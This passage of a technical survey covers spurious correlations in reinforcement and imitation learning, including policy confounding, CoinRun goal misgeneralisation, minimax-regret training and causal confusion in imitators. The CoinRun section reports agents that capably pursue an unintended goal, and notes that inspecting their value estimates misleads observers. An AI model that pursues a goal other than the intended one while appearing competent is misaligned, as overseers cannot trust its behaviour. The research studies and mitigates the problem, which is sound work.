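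Random actions did not help in Key2Door, apparently because small random deviations almost never bring an agent to the door without the key. In the follow-up paper's version of the corridor (*Breaking Habits*), an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has the key on about 99.9% of its visits to the cell next to the door. To get there without the key, it would have to walk the whole corridor in the wrong order.

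A large replay buffer or added noise is a sensible first choice in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. Noise is less suitable on a physical system that must avoid dangerous states. Too much noise also changes which policy is best. For example, an agent whose actions are often random should keep further from a cliff edge. A policy has failed if its score is high from the usual starting point but falling from unusual ones. Testers can detect this by starting some episodes in states that the policy has stopped visiting, such as the cell by the door without a key.

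### Training on advantages

*Breaking Habits*, which Suau published in 2025, identifies a remedy inside the training algorithm. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to a score. The score can be Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is again the total reward that the policy can expect from s. Engineers subtract V because it makes the updates less noisy. Suau proves that the subtraction also weakens habits.

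The argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the representation Φ drops a variable and so lumps several states together. The estimate of V is then an average over every state and action in the lump, including the pair that the algorithm is scoring. If that pair has probability P within the lump and the other pairs have an average value of Q̃, then V = P × Q + (1 − P) × Q̃. Subtracting this from Q gives

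A = (1 − P) × (Q − Q̃).

A pair that makes up nearly all of the experience in its lump gets a score near zero, while a rare pair gets almost the full difference between its value and that of the alternatives.

Suau calculated the scores for the cell next to the door in Key2Door, using a representation that contains only the agent's location. Moving right opens the door if the agent has the key.

| Probability of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Moving right with the key: Q / advantage | Moving right without the key: Q / advantage |
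|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 / 0.305 | 0 / −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 / 0.040 | 0 / −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 / 0.006 | 0 / −0.994 |

An agent that trains on Q gets a full push towards moving right on every visit with the key. On the rare visits without the key, moving right has a Q of zero, so the agent gets no correction. Training on advantages instead almost removes the push once the behaviour is routine, and heavily penalises the rare mistake of moving right without the key.

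The choice matters because real updates use small batches, and a batch may contain no visits without the key. With unlimited data it would make no difference, because subtracting V leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Larger batches should therefore help agents that train on Q, and they did in Key2Door and Diversion, but they had little effect in the T-Maze.

Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, on the three environments from *Bad Habits*, using ten random seeds. Agents trained on advantages did well on both the ordinary and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q did well only on the ordinary ones. Suau attributes PPO's failure in the earlier results, even though it normally uses advantages, to the fact that most implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, which puts them on a common scale and undoes the effect. When he switched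 normalisation on in Key2Door, the agents again failed on the altered version.

Reweighting rare pairs may not explain all of the benefit. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages also kept using many different routes, while those trained on Q settled on one route per signal. Varied routes protect against policy confounding even without reweighting. The two effects may well be connected, since smaller updates towards routine actions leave a policy less fixed, but the experiments do not separate them.

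Anyone who already trains with PPO can easily try this remedy by turning off advantage normalisation and comparing scores from unusual starting states. The theorem assumes that the estimate of Q comes at least partly from the rewards the agent actually received. If Q also comes from a network that ignores the key, the result no longer holds in this form. The evidence comes from three small grids that Suau and his colleagues designed to expose the problem, and they draw no conclusion about larger tasks. If the remedy fails, switching the neglected variable, as in the signal test above, will leave the agent's actions unchanged.

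### Correlations built into levels: CoinRun

A designer can create the same kind of problem by placing two things together in every level. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. The game can generate an almost unlimited number of levels, to test whether agents cope with ones they have not seen, but in every level, running to the right end also collects the coin.

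In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Each level had a coin worth a reward of 10, always against the wall at the right end. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

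Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where the agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" were indistinguishable in the training levels.

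They also proposed a formal criterion, under which a policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking policies than under a mixture of policies that optimise nothing. On scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the criterion gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking to a path that headed for the old goal, and about 7% to a path that wandered at random. The calculation is impractical in larger environments.

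An agent's score on levels with moved coins means little without a baseline, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a similar control, a coin that the agent couldn't see.

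It is also hard to determine which wrong goal an agent has learned. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, either as separate networks or as parts of one. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached it. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so inspecting the critic would have wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

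Other environments produced related failures. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. This may not count as an error, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In another game, opening a chest used up a key and earned the only reward. Agents trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to collect every key they could. They kept doing this when keys outnumbered chests and half of the keys were useless.

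### Randomising the levels

The usual remedy is domain randomisation, drawing training levels from a fixed distribution in which features vary at random. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. The variation doesn't always need to cover everything the agent will meet. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

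But agents can keep a shortcut even after it has become unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game with the cheese always in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese anywhere in a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did on mazes with the cheese in random places, but they still went by location until the region was quite large. The amount of variation an agent needs differs between a coin in a platform game and cheese in a maze, so researchers have to find it by experiment.

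Domain randomisation is the right starting point when engineers know which feature is misleading and can vary it. If it fails, the agent scores below its average on the rare levels that separate the feature from the goal. Engineers should compare the agent's score on those levels with that of a policy that cannot see the goal.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If nobody knows which feature is misleading, random levels may separate it from the goal too rarely to affect training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that looks for such levels automatically. The regret of policy π on level θ is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy for that level:

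G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy with the lowest regret on the mixture of levels, Λ, that is worst for it:

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

This makes training a contest between the agent and a program that chooses its levels, which researchers call the adversary. Consider a mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze, where the cheese usually is. Its regret is zero if the cheese is in the corner and large if the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that selects for high regret will therefore move the cheese out of the corner, or pick levels where it is already elsewhere, using only the mouse's scores as information about what it has learned. As the mouse learns to look for the cheese, its regret on those levels falls and the adversary becomes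 less likely to choose them.

Choosing levels for low reward would work less well than choosing them for high regret. A mouse gets no reward in a maze where walls surround the cheese, so an adversary that minimised reward would favour such mazes, even though the mouse can learn nothing from them. These mazes have zero regret because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results using distinguishing levels, which are levels where a policy can be perfect for the wrong goal and still lose more than some amount C of the true reward. Suppose these levels make up a share α of training and β of deployment, and that total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1.

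- Ordinary training can fail if α ≤ ε, where ε is how far the trained policy may fall short of the best average reward. Some policy within that margin pursues the wrong goal perfectly and loses more than β × C in deployment. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, for example, a mouse that ignores it loses at most 0.01 in average reward.
- Minimax-regret training cannot fail in this way. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

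The result about ordinary training proves only that a bad policy is possible. Whether training produces one depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13 × 13 grid. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, which they encoded six times in the agent's input to make it an attractive shortcut. The third usually had three keys and ten chests, but its distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomisation with two kinds of adversary. PLR⊥ (robust prioritised level replay) stores random levels on which the agent has high regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels.

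Domain randomisation led to the wrong goal in the corner and key games until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. Much longer training, tested only in the dish game, made it only slightly more robust. In the corner game, every version of minimax-regret training avoided the wrong goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, the adversaries chose distinguishing levels much more often than chance in almost every case. ACCEL with exact regret values, which came from a program that solved each maze, performed best. It was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

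The method still failed in several ways:

- PLR⊥ can only store levels that the random generator produces, so it failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent. ACCEL could succeed with none in the original distribution, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.
- Without a maze solver, the adversary has to estimate the best possible reward, and the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved on the level. If an agent has never played a level well, this estimate is too low and its regret looks small. In the key game, ACCEL with these estimates did worse than domain randomisation.
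- Some agents that did well overall had blind spots, positions where they still missed the cheese.
- Training took longer. Runs on the corner and dish games took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomisation.

The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything about a level. In the driving example, the car sees daylight and a sensor's report but not the traffic. If the adversary can choose when the sensor is wrong, it can pair any input with either kind of traffic. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret then chooses between cautious and normal driving by coin toss, and is right only 50% of the time. If the adversary controls daylight and traffic but the sensor's errors are random, the best policy is to follow the sensor. Engineers therefore need to choose carefully which features the adversary can change.

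Minimax-regret training is worth the extra effort when a simulator can generate the misleading cases, the reward is reliable in them, and engineers don't know in advance which cases they are. If the adversary rarely chooses levels where a suspected shortcut fails, even though the agent does badly on them, that suggests the regret estimates are wrong or the adversary can't generate those levels.

### Rewarding an agent for testing a suspected link

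Sometimes the levels are fixed, but the agent could break a correlation by acting differently. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, developed a method that rewards the agent for doing so. The method aims to learn a correct causal model of the environment, which a designer can then inspect or use. They evaluated it by the model's accuracy rather than the agent's performance.

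Their test environment, KeyChest, is a grid in which the agent must eat food to stay alive. The agent can also collect keys to open chests, which give the reward, and press a button to switch a lamp on and off. In two of the three versions, the placement of keys and food means that an agent usually has a key by the time it eats. A model trained on this experience tends to learn that keys improve health. Food is the true cause, but the food sensor is noisy and sometimes detects food where there is none, so the presence of a key adds useful information.

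The method repeats a cycle:

1. Collect experience and fit a model that predicts each variable from the values of all variables one step earlier. The strong links form the causal graph.
2. Create a temporary reward that encourages the agent to produce evidence against the current graph.
3. Train the agent on this reward, add its new experience to the data, and fit the model again.

Volodin and colleagues compared three rewards. The edge reward tests one link at a time. If f₁ increases f₂ in the model, the agent receives a reward of f₁ − f₂, so it does best by making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low. The node reward encourages the agent to set one variable to a chosen value while otherwise behaving much as before. The loss reward encourages it to reach situations where the model's predictions are wrong. In KeyChest, the informative experiment is to use the key on a chest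 and then eat, which shows that health improves without a key.

The goal resembles minimax regret, with policies in place of levels. The best graph is the one with the smallest prediction error under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = argmin over G of max over π of L_π(G),

where L_π(G) is the error of graph G on experience from policy π. Random exploration often isn't enough to find that policy. If the informative situation requires n particular choices in a row, with two options each time, a random agent makes them all with a probability of about 1/2ⁿ. Its data will then contain so few informative cases that a noisy but correct cause still predicts worse than the misleading one.

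In a version of KeyChest where items were placed randomly, so that keys and food had no special connection, agents acting at random could find the correct graph. In the two versions with the misleading correlation, agents acting at random or trained on the ordinary reward found it very rarely, if at all. Agents trained on the intervention rewards found it more often. The loss reward worked best on the fixed map, because it did not depend on choosing the right link or variable to test. With the edge and node rewards, agents stopped finding good policies as the number of variables or the complexity of the environment increased.

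This approach suits environments with a modest number of known variables, where the agent can safely take the actions that would separate a suspected cause from the variable correlated with it. It relied on variables that the researchers defined by hand and on a linear model, to which they added combinations of variables in advance, so it is far from learning directly from images. The method is failing if the suspected link persists over many rounds while the data still contain few cases that could contradict it, such as meals without a key. With the loss reward, the agent might also spend its time in random situations, where the prediction error never falls because no causal model can predict the outcome.

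## Imitation learning: telling the causes of an expert's actions from their by-products

An imitator has less to learn from than the agents in the last section, because it gets no feedback on whether its actions work. It is scored in training only on how well it predicts the expert's actions, so an input that reveals the expert's action without causing it can improve the score as much as a real cause.

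*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) compares two driving policies with identical networks. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on recorded data, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake only when the brake light is on. This failure, in which an imitator mistakes a by-product of the expert's actions for their cause, is called causal confusion.

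The light predicts braking because a driver who braked a moment ago is probably still braking, and the earlier braking also turned on the light. The driver's earlier action is a common cause of the light and the present action, so it is a confounder in the strict sense. Once the policy drives, its own earlier actions control the light. If it has not braked, the light stays off, and because the light is off, it does not brake. To avoid this, a policy has to predict what the expert would do if someone set the inputs from outside, p(action | do(inputs)), instead of p(action | inputs). For example, if someone else switched on the brake light, the expert would ignore it.

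### Better predictions, worse driving

The telltale sign of causal confusion is that an imitator performs worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues' most striking example comes from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, in which Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The training data was 2.5 million frames with the game's own navigation system as the expert. Only one of the policies was given the car's recent path.

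| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the expert's data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance driven between interventions | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. If the logarithm is natural, the policy with history typically gave the expert's action a probability of about 43%, compared with 37% for the policy without history. It predicted the expert better but drove about half as far between interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions.

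De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results are consistent with that, but they varied a lot between runs, and the experiment did not test which part of the history misled the policy. Their own experiments isolate the cause better. In five standard tasks, they added the expert's previous action to the input, as an extra number in two control problems and as a digit in the corner of the screen in three Atari games. Imitators given this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator given the digit had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played.

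### Searching for the inputs that matter

Standard methods of causal discovery can fail to identify the causes from the recordings alone. These methods test whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, so the test would wrongly rule out the real causes along with the nuisance variable. This happens because the past almost completely determines the present state, so the present state adds almost no information about the action. Such tasks are common, so de Haan and colleagues turned to interventions.

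Their method assumes that each of the n input variables either causes the expert's action or does not. A mask G, a list of n ones and zeros, records one guess about which variables are causes. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a single network on all the masks at once. For each example, draw a mask at random, set the hidden inputs to zero, and give the network both the masked input and the mask. The policy for mask G is π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item. Training minimises the average error in predicting the expert's action.
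2. Give each variable a weight wᵢ, starting at zero, and draw a mask with probability proportional to exp(Σ wᵢGᵢ). Variables with higher weights are more likely to stay visible.
3. Let the policy for that mask act for one episode and record its total reward.
4. Refit the weights by linear regression on all the masks and rewards so far, then return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of episodes, keep the most probable mask, which is the one that shows every variable with a positive weight.

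This version needs only the total reward for each episode. If there is no reward but the expert is available, a second version can be used instead. It runs a mixture of the policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each mask by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. In the driving example, the policies would disagree about what to do when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off. The driver's answer would lower the scores of masks that show the light but hide the pedestrian.

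With trial runs, the method found the correct mask on MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After tens of episodes, its reward came close to that of an imitator trained without the previous action in its input. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by trial and error until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

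De Haan and colleagues compared the expert-query version of their method with DAgger, a standard remedy for imitators that drift into situations the expert never met. DAgger runs the imitator, asks the expert to label the states it reaches, and retrains on those labels. The mask search earned more reward with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert does not always lead to higher reward. Trial runs helped on all three games, and on two of them the method fully closed the gap caused by the extra digit.

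The method has two main limits:

- **It needs disentangled inputs**, in which each variable is either a cause or a nuisance. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. For the Atari games, they first had to train an encoder that turned each picture into 30 or 50 separate numbers.
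- **The number of masks grows exponentially**, to about a billion for 30 variables. The weights avoid the need to try them all, but they treat each variable's contribution as independent of the others. The search could therefore struggle if two inputs are useful only together.

Later methods avoid the search, but each needs something else in its place.

### When the by-product is the previous action

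*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments used the same nuisance variable, the previous action. Two successive camera frames often reveal what the driver just did, so an imitator can find the previous action without a digit on the screen. If the expert's actions also change slowly, copying the last one predicts the next one very well. For example, if a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, the recording might contain 200 decisions with one switch from brake to throttle. Copying the previous decision is then right 99.5% of the time, but a car that does this will never set off. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem.

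They tested for it by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six simulated robots, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was about eight times lower for the imitator on Hopper and 38 times lower on a simulated humanoid. The more predictable an imitator's actions were relative to the expert's, the less reward it tended to earn, and some running robots never started to move.

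The obvious remedy is to remove all information about the previous action from the network's internal representation e, but this goes too far. The previous and next actions are closely related, so removing one would remove much of the other. Wen and colleagues therefore remove only what the two do not share. They train an adversary, a second network that tries to work out the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e, and they also give the adversary the correct next action aₜ. The encoder learns to make the adversary fail, or in other words to maximise

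H(aₜ₋₁ | e, aₜ),

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both e and the next action are known. The encoder gains nothing by hiding information that aₜ already reveals, so it can keep what it needs for predicting aₜ. A further penalty on the total information in e discourages it from passing on other irrelevant details.

This method needs only the recordings, with no reward, trial runs or expert on call. But engineers have to know that the previous action is the problem, and it isn't always. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne and colleagues (2025) found that recent diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, often relied too little on past actions instead. They trained the policies to predict past actions as well as future ones and reported a threefold improvement in policies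 with long histories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) attributes at least part of the gain to another step in their procedure, freezing an image encoder trained on short histories.

Wen and colleagues' predictability test is therefore a sensible first step, since removing information about past actions from a policy that already neglects them would probably make it worse. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robots that select a few key frames from their history, notes that long histories also contain many irrelevant patterns in time that a policy can learn to rely on, even without a record of past actions. Researchers have not solved the problem for robots. *Workspace Models* (2026) still lists causal confusion and copying among the reasons why policies that see their whole history perform poorly.

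### Changing how the demonstrations start

Engineers can often choose the state in which a robot or simulator starts, even if they can't intervene later. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use this to decide which inputs to hide from the imitator. They draw starting states from a distribution they choose, let the expert act from each one, and test for statistical dependence. The method hides an input unless some part of the starting state is related both to that input and to one of the expert's actions soon afterwards.

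In the driving example, whether the brake light is on at the start of a recording might depend on how the recording happened to begin. If the same circumstances also affected where the pedestrian stood, the light and the pedestrian would be correlated and the test would keep both. If engineers choose the pedestrian's position independently, that correlation disappears. The method can then hide the light and keep the pedestrian visible, because the pedestrian's position still affects what the camera sees and whether the driver brakes.

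Pfrommer and colleagues prove that their method never hides a real cause, provided that the dependence test gives correct answers and the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a known time, and uses only observations that reflect the underlying state. The method can still leave a nuisance variable visible, but they also prove that choosing the starting states reduces such errors. Like the mask search, it needs disentangled inputs. They demonstrated it on two simple systems, a two-jointed arm and a pole balanced on a cart, so its value for more complicated robots is unclear.

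### Dropping objects from the picture

A method called OREO needs nothing beyond the recorded images and actions. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, start with an imitator that had learned Pong from ordinary screens. It played poorly when they covered the score, while an imitator that had trained with the score covered could play with or without it. OREO makes it harder for an imitator to depend on any single object in this way. It has two stages:

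1. An image encoder learns to describe each region of the picture with one of 512 codes. Regions that look alike, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.
2. While the imitator trains, OREO randomly picks about half of the codes for each picture and blanks out every region that has one of them.

Ordinary dropout, which blanks out individual units at random, is less effective than OREO because the remaining parts of an object still reveal it. On 27 Atari games with the previous action on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, compared with 73.2% for plain behavioural cloning and 79.0% for ordinary dropout. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few high-scoring games account for much of this gain. OREO had the best score of the eight methods on 15 of the 27 games.

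OREO takes little compute to try, since it only doubled the training time from three hours to six. But it treats the ball and the score alike, because it uses no information about which objects matter. Pfrommer and colleagues object that it reduces an imitator's reliance on a nuisance variable without eliminating that reliance.

### Recording where the expert looks

People mostly look at what matters to their next action. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded this with an eye tracker while people played 15 Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in the CARLA simulator for 71 minutes. For each frame they built a map g of where the person was looking, including fainter traces of where the person looked just before and after. They then trained the imitator to minimise

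L = L_BC + λ × (average squared difference between the network's activation map and g),

where L_BC is the usual imitation error and λ sets how much the gaze counts. The second term encourages the network to respond strongly to the regions that the expert looked at and weakly to everything else. The trained policy does not need an eye tracker.

The researchers compared methods by their average improvement over behavioural cloning across the 15 games. They also tested GMD, an earlier method that uses gaze to decide which parts of a network to drop, but it needs gaze data when the trained policy runs as well as during training.

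| Method | Ordinary games | Games that display the previous action |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GMD | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with OREO | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | 22.7% | 32.7% |

On average, GABRIL was thus no better than OREO on ordinary games but much better when the screen contained an obvious distraction. Results also varied widely between games. With the previous action shown on screen, GABRIL raised the score on DemonAttack from 263 to 437 but made no difference on RoadRunner. In the driving simulator, it improved on behavioural cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. The driving results come from one trained model per method, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

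Eye tracking makes demonstrations harder to collect, but experts do not have to record their gaze in every one. In two of the games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with gaze data for only 20% of the frames. The theory behind GABRIL assumes that irrelevant objects never affect where an expert looks, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues admit is not always true. They also say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem. Gaze can steer a network away from a digit in the corner, but it can't hide the previous action when the movement of relevant objects reveals it.

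### Asking the teacher what matters

Robots that handle objects face the same problem. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that a robot's performance dropped sharply after a mild change to its surroundings, because the policy had relied on the surroundings as well as on the cube it was meant to handle. More varied data can help, but a teacher can also simply point out what matters.

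*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives teachers two ways to show a robot which objects matter. They attach small printed markers to important objects before a demonstration, and they describe what they are doing during it, for example by saying "pick up the cup". Training has two phases. In the first, the software blacks out everything except the marked or named objects, and a network learns to predict the markers' positions and the teacher's actions. In the second, another network learns to extract the same features from the full picture, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor instructions. The software also paints over the markers in the training pictures so that the robot doesn't come to depend on seeing them.

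In one simulated task, a robot arm learned to pick up a red block from 120 demonstrations in which the block was always on the left or right of a table. When Dai and colleagues put the block in the centre, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up, while robots trained with five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. This comparison probably overstates CIVIL's advantage, because its training also included pictures of the block in random positions, labelled with the block's location but without demonstrations, so the centre was not entirely new to it.

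A user study offers a fairer test because it counted the time that markers take. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues then trained one policy with CIVIL and one with behavioural cloning, each on about seven minutes of demonstrations. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests with CIVIL and about 40% with cloning, even though cloning had 15 demonstrations and CIVIL only 13. The study was small, with nine test layouts and three training runs per method, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. Still, the large gap suggests that a few seconds spent on markers can help more than extra demonstrations.

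The method depends on teachers knowing what they rely on. Dai and colleagues assume they do, which is reasonable for a task involving a cup and a coffee machine but less so for skills that people find hard to explain.

### When the expert sees something the imitator cannot

The remedies so far assume that the imitator's inputs include the real causes. If the expert used information that the recording lacks, masking inputs cannot recover it, and even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour may fail. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when imitation is still possible, assuming that the reward is not recorded but that engineers know the causal graph, including where hidden variables enter it.

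Let X be the action and Y the reward. The expert's performance is imitable if the recordings determine a policy that gives the same distribution of Y as the expert, in every model that fits the graph. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is possible if and only if the imitator can observe some set of variables Z for which

X and Y are independent given Z, in the graph without the arrows that leave X.

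The policy then chooses X with the expert's own probabilities, P(x | z). Removing the arrows out of X leaves only the paths between the action and the reward that don't reflect the action's effects. The variables in Z must block all of these paths, a requirement called the π-backdoor criterion.

Imitation can fail when the expert sees something the imitator can't. Suppose drones film cars on a motorway and record their positions and speeds, Z, but can't see the tail light of the car ahead, L, which the drivers also watch. The light affects both the driver's action, X, and its outcome, Y, so the path X ← L → Y stays open. In the numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1, and Z and L are independent, with each value equally likely. The reward is 1 if the driver accelerates when Z and L are equal and holds back when they differ. The expert sees both and always earns 1. In the recordings, however,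 the driver accelerates half the time whatever the value of Z. An imitator that copies these probabilities earns 0.5 on average, and no policy that sees only Z can do better.

**An example that passes.** Suppose instead that drivers react to the tail light but the light has no effect of its own on the reward. The reward then depends only on the action X and on Z. If an imitator accelerates with the same probability as the driver for each value of Z, every combination of X and Z occurs as often as it does with the driver. The imitator therefore earns the same reward on average, even though it can't predict each of the driver's actions.

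Zhang and colleagues also show that an extra input can do harm here, though for a different reason than in the brake-light example. They added the braking of a car in the left lane, W, which depends on the tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward but not the expert's speed. Z passes the test alone but not together with W. An imitator that uses W ties its speed to the weather. In their experiment, the difference between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 with Z alone and 0.2937 with both inputs, where zero means a perfect match.

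Imitation is sometimes possible even when the criterion is not met, because the criterion uses only the graph and the recorded probabilities can provide further information. If a recorded variable S carries all of the action's influence on the reward, it may be possible to find a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of S, and therefore of the reward.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), extended the criterion to sequences of actions, but the calculation becomes impractical over thousands of steps. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), made the calculation manageable by assuming that causes act only within a short window and in the same way at every step. They tested this on simulated robots walking through mazes. In one task, a four-legged robot copies an expert that knows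 which way it is facing. The imitator has only a compass, and a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot. The criterion excludes the compass because the compass affects nothing and its reading mixes direction with wind. In the other task, tremors disturb a humanoid robot and its vibration sensor in a similar way.

The table gives success rates after the wind or tremors changed. The last column shows results for the better of two methods that Tagor and colleagues built for long tasks. Both methods also let the imitator practise in the simulator.

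| Maze | Expert | Cloning with all inputs | Cloning with chosen inputs | Best new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The choice of inputs made the largest difference for the four-legged robot. On longer tasks, choosing the right inputs was not enough, because small errors in plain cloning accumulated until the robot left the expert's path. The last row is weak evidence, since the expert rarely succeeded. The imitators with chosen inputs also received several recent time steps, which may explain part of their advantage. But imitators with and without the compass did about equally well in training, so the change in the wind is the more likely reason for the gap.

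Practice in the simulator did not protect the imitators that used every input. GAIL had coped with having the previous action as an input in de Haan and colleagues' Hopper test, presumably because practice exposed it to the by-products of its own actions. In the mazes, its success rate was zero because the usual pattern of wind and tremors changed only after practice.

Tagor and colleagues got these results without full imitability. The expert's sense of direction is missing from the imitator's inputs, so the strict condition fails, but position, speed and joint angles were enough for a good approximation. The method does need a correct causal graph. If an engineer did not know that wind disturbs the compass and left that arrow out, the method might keep the compass, and evaluation in the usual wind would not reveal the mistake.

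## Robot datasets: breaking the link between scene and task

The imitators in the last section mostly learned one task from one set of demonstrations. Engineers train general-purpose robots by behavioural cloning on many tasks at once, using recordings pooled from many laboratories. Pooling can create a correlation that none of the separate sets contains.

Suppose one laboratory records a robot picking up bananas, always with the camera on the left, and another records a robot picking up watermelons, always with the camera on the right. Camera position can't predict the task within either laboratory, where neither varies, but it predicts the task perfectly once the data are pooled. The laboratory is a common cause of the camera position and the task, so it is a confounder in the strict sense. A robot trained on the pooled data can choose its task from the scene and ignore the instruction.

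### The spoon and the Coke can

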